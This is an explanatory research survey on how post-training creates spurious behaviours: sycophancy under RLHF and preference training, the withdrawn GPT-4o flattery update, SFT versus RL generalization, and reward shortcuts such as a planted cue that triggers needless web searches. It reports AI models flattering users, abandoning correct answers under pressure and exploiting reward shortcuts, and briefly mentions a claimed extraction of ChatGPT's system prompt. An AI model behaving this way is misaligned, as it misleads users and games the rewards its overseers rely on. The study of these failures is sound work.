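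The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its scores on the items. To set the initial weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave a language model the full constitution and asked it to rank several responses to each prompt. They fitted the weights that best predicted about 800 of these rankings. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and each model scored and ranked the responses used for its own training.

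Praise alone is a poor measure of sycophancy because the work may deserve it. The grader therefore removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the model and compares the two judgments. If the model rates a poem higher only when the user says they like it, the original response scores high on sycophancy.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. For Gemma, the reward would therefore have encouraged sycophancy, even though the model that produced the rankings had the constitution in its prompt.

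The positive weight does not prove that Gemma favored sycophancy itself, because the weight on one feature depends on which other features vary with it, as the previous section explained for DPO. If sycophantic responses also had a quality that the rubric measured badly, the weight on the sycophancy item could partly reflect that quality. Either way, the resulting reward would still favor sycophantic responses, and an explicit weight makes this easy to see and correct.

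Gaebler and colleagues tested a direct correction by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. The penalty also applied to responses that moved away from the user's opinion just to appear independent, so a model could not avoid it by contradicting every user. For each training prompt, they selected the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, then trained the model on these responses with SFT.

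They then asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and maths solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. The user's opinion still had some influence, partly because the grader sometimes gave sycophantic responses too low a score for sycophancy.

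They also fitted the weights with constraints on their signs. Desirable behaviors could not have negative weights, and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The researchers left the two items on political argument unconstrained. The fitted reward therefore can't directly encourage sycophancy, but it may not penalize it either, because the weight can be zero. When they repeated the penalty experiment from this starting point, they got similar results.

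The constraint had little effect on how well the rubric reward agreed with ordinary reward models about helpful and harmful responses. For Gemma and Qwen, the rubric reward's rankings had correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with those of the ordinary reward models. This agreement does not necessarily mean that the rubric reward is good, because ordinary reward models can have the biases that the constraint is meant to exclude.

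A rubric can also limit how much bias a reward model learns from biased preferences. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data on job recommendations so that more of the preferences matched gender stereotypes. As the bias increased, language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, for films as well as jobs. Recommendations changed little under the rubric reward, with or without the sign constraints. The relevant rubric item measured whether a person's apparent gender changed the response, but not which gender benefited, so it could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

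The comparison somewhat favors the rubric. The researchers fitted its weights to the altered preferences and to unaltered rankings from three other tasks, but trained the ordinary reward models only on job preferences. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the rubric's weights stable.

The rubric does not rule out reward bias substitution either. Selecting from a fixed set of responses limits what a language model can exploit, but reinforcement learning lets it search for new responses that score well. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimization could shift training toward behaviors the rubric omits.

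## Sycophancy and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Users are often right, so agreement and correctness tend to occur together in training data, and a model can learn to agree as a shortcut. The core feature is whether the user's belief is true. A model that gives an answer because the user believes it is relying on a spurious feature, agreement, and the result is sycophancy when the belief is false.

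Like the reward-model tests in the previous section, tests of language models mostly use questions that the model answers correctly by itself.

### Testing with and without a stated belief

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of models from different stages of training. Each multiple-choice question appears once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The two prompts are a counterfactual pair because they differ only in that sentence.

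Whether the answer changes depends on how much the sentence influences the model and on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two by measuring

lead = log P(correct answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the answer a user will suggest 25%. The correct answer's lead, measured as the difference in natural log probability, is about 0.88. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 2%, and the lead is 3.86. If the user's claim reduces both leads by 1.5, the base model changes its answer but the post-trained model doesn't. The post-trained model would look less sycophantic even though the claim influenced both models equally.

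In other tests, the user objects after the model has answered, for example with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Like the flip rate, these tests need a control, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used conversations that already contained a verdict on a short moral story, after which the user either disagreed or made a neutral remark. Partway through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, the model's probability of abandoning the verdict was 46% after the neutral remark and 24 percentage points higher after disagreement.

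### Before and after preference training

Early results conflicted about where sycophancy comes from. According to Yao and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

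*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in several commercial assistants and a possible cause in the preference data. People tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). Many researchers have since attributed sycophancy to preference training.

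*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The pushback test measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. The opinion test measures how often it agrees with the user's views on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% is neutral.

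| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

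Preference training increased the score in three of these six cases, by 2 to 7 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions for Olmo 3, came during RLVR. A third test measures social sycophancy by counting behaviors such as emotional validation and indirect advice. Its scores rose by 27 to 35 points from the base model to the SFT model and changed by at most 4 points during preference training. But validating someone's feelings need not involve a false belief, so this test covers more than sycophancy as defined here.

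Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. Their results support this for the three models they tested, but all three were trained with DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model, so the results provide little evidence about RLHF in the strict sense. The base models' high pushback scores may also partly reflect unstable answers, like those Huang and Cai found when they tested a neutral remark.

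Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy by finding a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measuring how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. This evidence is weaker, partly because the highest-scoring datasets contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. In addition, DPO learns from the differences between preferred and rejected responses, and the preferred ones scored higher in all three models. Other models that had already had preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of its sycophancy could have come from that training.

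In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Olmo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then raised 11 kinds of objection. Olmo 3 changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. For Tülu 3, DPO slightly reduced the rate, as in Yang and colleagues' pushback test.

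The two results for Olmo 3 may differ because the studies put different amounts of pressure on the model. Blank and colleagues used short objections, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to detailed justifications and citations. These rebuttals already changed most of the SFT model's answers, which left less room for DPO to increase the rate.

Yao and colleagues' results also depend on the kind of pressure. A claim placed before the question already influenced every base model they tested, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. Base models mostly kept their answers after a simple objection, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as readily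 as uncertain ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have been harder to sway when its confidence was high.

Huang and Cai found more yielding in base models than Yao and colleagues did. Across 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, yielding was usually present before post-training, which then increased or reduced it. The median change from base to final model was 11 points. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply late in pretraining, when Ai2 added data containing instructions. However, Huang and Cai planted both possible verdicts, so a model that abandoned a wrong verdict also counted as yielding. The user in their test also stated an opposing opinion, which is stronger than the simple objection in Yao and colleagues' test.

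Post-training can also change which questions a model is sycophantic on, even when it barely changes its average level of sycophancy. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions Tülu 3 8B would give in to pressure on, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding results from another model trained from the same base removed 19%.

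### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculate what should happen when RLHF optimizes a fixed reward. They use the formula for the best possible trained model from the previous section, written as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)).

Here β is the strength of optimization, the inverse of the penalty β in the previous section, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, usually an SFT model. For a prompt with a false belief, let A be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The theorem is

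change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance and Z, the average of e^(βr), are both taken over the starting model's responses. Z is always positive. Optimization therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than the others.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with a false belief and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0.5. With β = 2, the new agreement rate is

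0.3e² / (0.3e² + 0.7e¹) ≈ 54%.

The same result follows from the odds. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and optimization multiplies them by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. The table shows this calculation for models that assign a higher probability to the right answer.

| Agreement before optimization | After, with β = 2 | After, with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
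| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

With β = 2, a model that agrees 1% of the time barely changes, because it produces few agreeing responses to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the problem. This holds for moderate optimization, but the last column shows that strong optimization can overcome considerable confidence.

The average reward determines the direction of the change only when β is small. Suppose all agreeing responses earn 1, while corrections usually earn 0 but earn 3 one time in ten. Agreeing responses have the higher average reward, and with β = 0.5 their share rises from 30% to 34%. With β = 2, the few corrections that earn 3 gain so much weight that the share of agreeing responses falls to 7%.

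Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. In the original example, the reward model picks an agreeing response whenever the N candidates include one. With four candidates, this happens 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time.

### How labelers' preferences produce the reward gap

In RLHF, people choose between a response that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it, and their choices create a gap in reward between the two kinds of response. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, don't directly show which kind should score higher. Optimization then amplifies the gap.

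Shapira and colleagues measure labeler bias as the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response over the correction. If the reward model fits people's preferences perfectly, the average reward gap between the two responses equals this number. People need to choose the agreeing response only about 62% of the time to produce the gap of 0.5 in the example.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap in average reward. Suppose 90% of them beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse the false belief so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09 because the few crude endorsements lower the average reward.

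People may choose a response that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They did not test whether having someone else rate the responses reduces the bias, as it should if they are right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

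### How common the reward gap is

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test, which is based mainly on the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA question sets. The user suggests an answer in some prompts and questions the model's first answer in others. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three open reward models: DeBERTa-v3 with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver with 7 billion.

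Agreeing responses had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer. Whether optimization would increase sycophancy overall depends on how often agreement gets the higher reward, how large the reward gaps are, and how often the starting model agrees.

The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles, since a response that supports the user could be more encouraging or less hedged. The comparison did not control for length or tone. The three reward models are small, and they are older than most of those in the previous section, where newer reward models still sometimes favored a user's wrong suggestion.

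Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They applied best-of-N selection to an SFT model based on Llama 3 8B. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. This result was likely in advance, because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the responses. The test still shows that the gaps carry over from one model's responses to another's, because the responses used to measure them came from different models.

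A published version of the same SFT model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method for RLHF, was also more sycophantic than the SFT model. This is direct evidence that sycophancy can rise during RLHF, but it comes from one pair of models. It also doesn't show that the reward gap caused the increase, because other parts of the training could have contributed.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

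Like Gaebler and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues correct the reward by subtracting a penalty:

corrected reward = r − λA, for prompts with a false belief.

They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement on a prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its other responses. In the original example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the difference in reward and keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty therefore doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there.

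They prove that, among all models that agree with the user no more often than the starting model does, this one is closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Optimization still favors better responses, both among those that agree with the user and among those that correct the user. In the example, the penalty lowers the average original reward from about 0.77 to 0.65, entirely because the model gives up the extra reward for agreement.

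The example leaves out any loss of helpfulness, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty to measure that loss. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but leave open whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not generalize, so they suggest a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This controls agreement on average, but it could still rise on some prompts.

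A practical penalty requires detecting both agreement and false beliefs. If the detector labels a true belief as false, training will reward the model for contradicting a user who is right, as Tülu 3 did with true claims about inventions. Agreement is also hard to detect when a response endorses a belief by omission. Under strong optimization, the model could learn to give agreeable responses that the detector misses.

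### How real training may differ

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and can change the responses to each prompt independently. The part about labelers also assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can represent any preference. In practice, training usually stops before the optimum, reward models make mistakes, and every update changes weights that the model uses for many prompts. A model can therefore become more sycophantic on prompts unlike any in its training data.

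Blank and colleagues found a likely example in Olmo 3. They used a language model to label whether each response in the DPO data agreed with the user. It labeled 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. Sycophancy still more than doubled during DPO, even though the data did not reward agreement with false beliefs.

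The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the responses. In about half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On Blank and colleagues' test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the pair's sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

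Among the models that wrote the responses, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic. The trained models may therefore have learned another behavior of capable models, such as responding more readily to follow-up instructions, that also made them give in to objections. Either way, removing a few bad examples probably wouldn't help. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely related to the change in behavior, with little effect.

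SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO. KTO and five other preference methods increased it at least as much as DPO. Much of the effect therefore came from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, even though few of the pairs resembled the test conversations. Blank and colleagues suggest using writers with similar levels of sycophancy for the preferred and rejected responses.

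### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

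OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account says that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

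As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives corrections 0.5 more than agreement, while the thumbs reward gives agreement 1 more than corrections. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, corrections earn 0.35 more overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, agreement earns 0.1 more. Changing only the weights therefore reverses the direction of optimization. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation.

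OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users prefer agreement, such a trial can favor a sycophantic model for the same reason the reward does.

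The account establishes that OpenAI added the thumbs reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but not that the reward caused the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes in the update may have contributed. It reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday to reduce sycophancy, so the two versions would likely differ whatever the original cause.

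## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when rules or wording change

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can directly reward a model for agreeing with the user, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers. Many researchers expect RLVR to teach more general skills than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. This expectation comes largely from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared the two methods on tasks whose rules or appearance changed after training.

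### Card games and street directions

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The training prompts state that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, while the test prompts state that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model follows a written route through city streets. It gives its moves as compass directions in training and as relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues also changed the images, training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in other cities.

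The stated rule is a core feature because it determines what a jack is worth. But the rule never varies in training, so a model that reads it and a model that always treats a jack as 10 give the same answers.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker scored each answer and returned feedback, and the model could then try again.

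| Change at test time | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered all six scores, and reinforcement learning raised them. In the largest drop, the share of individual moves the model got right fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. The model could already use the new direction words before SFT, so SFT destroyed an existing ability rather than failing to teach a general one.

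Reinforcement learning helped much less with the new card values, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gain also depended on the number of attempts allowed. In the text version, it was 0.48 points with one attempt per problem and 5.99 points with ten.

The reinforcement learning runs also used only one rule, so the reward gave the model no more reason to read the rule than SFT did. The results probably differed because reinforcement learning changed the model less. It reinforces answers that the model already produces, which leaves more of its ability to follow instructions intact. Several later studies have found that models trained this way stay closer to their starting point.

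### What SFT contributes beforehand

Chu and colleagues needed some SFT before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. But when they started from a checkpoint over-trained with SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule. Similarly, some of Tülu 3's cues persisted through its later training stages.

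Very little SFT may be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In experiments by Misra and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone reached 35.0% accuracy, but it reached 69.3% when it followed SFT on eight corrupted examples that showed the right format. Across all their training runs, accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

A model that scores higher after SFT can score lower after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), models fine-tuned on varied examples scored about 5% lower than models trained repeatedly on a smaller set, but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the starting model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong.

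### Varied prompts and written reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SFT's failures came from training on prompts that never changed. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. Some test prompts renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

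After SFT on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar commands and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompt but made the game accept only the familiar commands, and the model's score rose to 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it used the familiar commands even when the prompt gave new ones. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 90% in the same test.

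They tried two changes to the SFT data. The first varied the prompts, with random words for the four moves in each Sokoban example and several values for the face cards, none above 10. The second added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows Qwen's results.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Cards, all faces worth 5 | Cards, faces worth 11, 12 and 13 |
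|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 80% | 80% |

With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning in all four columns. The last column uses the same rule change as Chu and colleagues. Varied prompts had almost no effect on its scores, although they helped a lot when the face cards were worth 5. With face cards worth 11 to 13, the model must read the new rule and also calculate with numbers it did not practice on, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it ignored the rule.

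The results are weaker evidence about SFT as a method than they seem. The reasoning in the SFT data came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and only responses with correct answers were kept, so SFT trained models to copy what reinforcement learning had produced. Lin and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with varied prompts, so the fairest comparison is with SFT on reasoning without varied prompts. In that comparison, SFT did better on the card game, but when the new Sokoban commands mixed letters and symbols, it scored 22% and reinforcement learning scored 55%.

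Llama solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, so that run is a poor baseline. For every method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the test sets. A developer who did not know how the rules or wording would change could not have selected a checkpoint this way.

Reinforcement learning can also use more training data than SFT, because it samples many attempts at each problem while SFT often uses only one answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT generalized much better on Qwen models when it had as many correct attempts to learn from as reinforcement learning did. Matching the total number of attempts, right and wrong, made the two methods generalize equally well. SFT did better still when its data came from a carefully chosen mixture of sources instead of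 only a larger model.

| Study | What it holds equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, computation and the single training rule | Only reinforcement learning learns from the model's own attempts, with feedback and retries |
| Lin and colleagues | Tasks, models and, in some versions, the use of written reasoning | Only SFT has varied prompts, and it copies reasoning from an RL-trained model |
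| Hou and colleagues | Number of correct attempts, or of all attempts | Source of the answers |

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measure whether training damages existing abilities, not whether it teaches new ones that transfer. The drop in performance on direction words is an example of such damage. The replies make it hard to attribute SFT's weaker performance to its objective, since better data closed the gap on these tasks. They do not settle whether reinforcement learning would outperform SFT again if it were given equally varied prompts.

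### Replacing events with letters

Giving the Sokoban moves random names prevents a model from relying on particular words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) similarly renames whole events, so a question about whether husbands set an alarm becomes a question about an event called A. The model can then use only the logical relationships in the question, not what it already associates with husbands or alarms.

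GPT-4o-mini finds the events and replaces them with placeholders. The method assigns each one a random capital letter, which stops any letter from becoming a new cue. Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the rewritten questions and rewrote the test questions in the same way.

In PrOntoQA, one of Gui and Ji's two benchmarks, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. One test set has sensible statements like those in training. Gui and Ji made a second by swapping events so that the statements conflict with common sense, and a third with made-up words. The table shows accuracy for models trained to give only the answer.

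| Training | Sensible | Against common sense | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ordinary SFT | 99.75% | 61.50% | 71.25% |
| 100 examples, letters | 89.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% |
| 90% of the data, ordinary SFT | 100.00% | 58.00% | 77.25% |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.25% | 91.50% | 95.50% |

Training on far more ordinary data did not improve accuracy on statements that conflict with common sense, because all of that data had the same bias. Using letters raised accuracy on those statements by 22 to 34 points. Gui and Ji say that the drop in accuracy on familiar questions is consistently within 3%, but it was nearly 11 points with 100 examples. The drop almost disappeared with more data.

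The other benchmark, CLadder, consists of formal questions about cause and effect. With 100 examples and written reasoning, letters raised accuracy on the swapped version from 68.9% to 78.0%. With 90% of the data, ordinary SFT was slightly ahead, at 95.7% compared with 94.6%. Ordinary training showed little sign of bias between sensible and swapped questions on this benchmark, so letters mainly helped the model learn from fewer examples.

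The test questions also use letters in place of the events, so the misleading events never appear in the fine-tuned model's input. The scores therefore describe the whole procedure and don't show that the model itself has lost the shortcut. Hiding the events at test time doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because ordinary SFT reached only 77.25% on questions that hid them with made-up words.

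Some of the bias probably predates fine-tuning. GPT-4o, which had no training on this task, scored 85% on statements that fit common sense and 67% on those that conflict with it. The method works only where the answer depends on logic alone. For example, replacing the events in a restaurant review with letters could remove the reviewer's verdict.

### Why a correct-answer reward can preserve a shortcut

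RLVR usually checks only the final answer. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which concerns telling real faces from fakes, divides the average reward into two parts:

average reward = P(right answer from sound reasoning) + P(right answer from a shortcut).

If glare usually accompanies fake faces in training, a model can earn the reward by treating glare as proof of a fake. It will then reject real faces when brighter light causes glare.

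GRPO gives each response a score, called its advantage, that determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. Four reach the right answer by a shortcut, two reach it by sound reasoning and two are wrong. The average reward is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The shortcut gets twice as much reinforcement as sound reasoning because the model uses it twice as often.

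Reinforcement learning can favor a shortcut that sometimes fails. If the shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of the training problems and the model's careful reasoning does so for only 70%, the shortcut earns more reward until the reasoning is right more than 90% of the time. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that right answers to harder problems more often came with flawed reasoning, and that for many of the problems models failed to learn, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training.

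Guessing creates the same difficulty. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO sets the size of its advantages so that lucky guesses count for less. The change improved results on search tasks and on maths problems with few possible answers. It only matched GRPO on maths problems with open answers, where a guess is less likely to be right.

Reinforcement learning penalizes a shortcut on problems where the shortcut fails, so the choice of problems is crucial. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before scoring, compares the incentives in a theoretical remark. Suppose a shortcut fails on 1% of the SFT examples but on 20% of the more varied reinforcement learning problems. Replacing it with a rule that always works improves SFT's predictions on only 1% of the data, but raises the average reward in reinforcement learning by 20 points.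 This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to remove some shortcuts, but its advantage over SFT comes from the problems and would largely disappear if both methods used the same ones.

### A planted cue for web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in RLVR and tested the model when the cues no longer matched the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where a Python tool can help. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for using tools.

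In one version, every factual question began with a source label containing "WEB_INDEX_742", and no maths problem did. After training, the researchers gave the model maths problems with and without the label. They also tested the original model and a copy trained without the label. The DeepMath problems are like those in training, while GSM8K is a separate set of school maths problems. The table shows how often each model searched the web.

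| Model | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Trained without the cue | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Trained with the cue | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained with the cue and a penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The label made the model search on about 40% of simple maths problems. It barely affected the other models, which is strong evidence that training on the cue caused the shortcut. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have detected the problem. Most of these searches also wouldn't count as shortcuts under the definition in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), which requires the answer to fail once the hint is removed.

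Two other cues that suggest searching or formatted answers had similar effects, with increases of 8 to 22 points. The effect depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with factual questions. An instruction to put the answer inside answer tags raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when it appeared only on factual questions in training, by about 12 points when 80% or 90% of the prompts with it were factual, and by zero at 70%. This looks like a threshold, but its position is uncertain because each condition had one training run of only 30 updates.

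The maths problems in training included cues that suggest programming, such as a notebook header, but adding these cues to factual questions did not make the model use Python. Yang and colleagues think a model must learn to use a tool well before a cue can trigger it. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%. Another possible explanation is that searching earned more reward and Python did not, which would have given the model no reason to link the cues to Python. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

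The cue's meaning also mattered. When the programming cues appeared on factual questions instead, they raised web searches on maths questions by at most 3.5 points. The model had learned to search just as reliably in that setting, so a perfect correlation and a useful tool were not enough to produce a strong shortcut.

The penalty in the last row of the table uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each tool call is necessary, and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. It eliminated the unnecessary searches without lowering maths accuracy. But the published results for this version cover only maths, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

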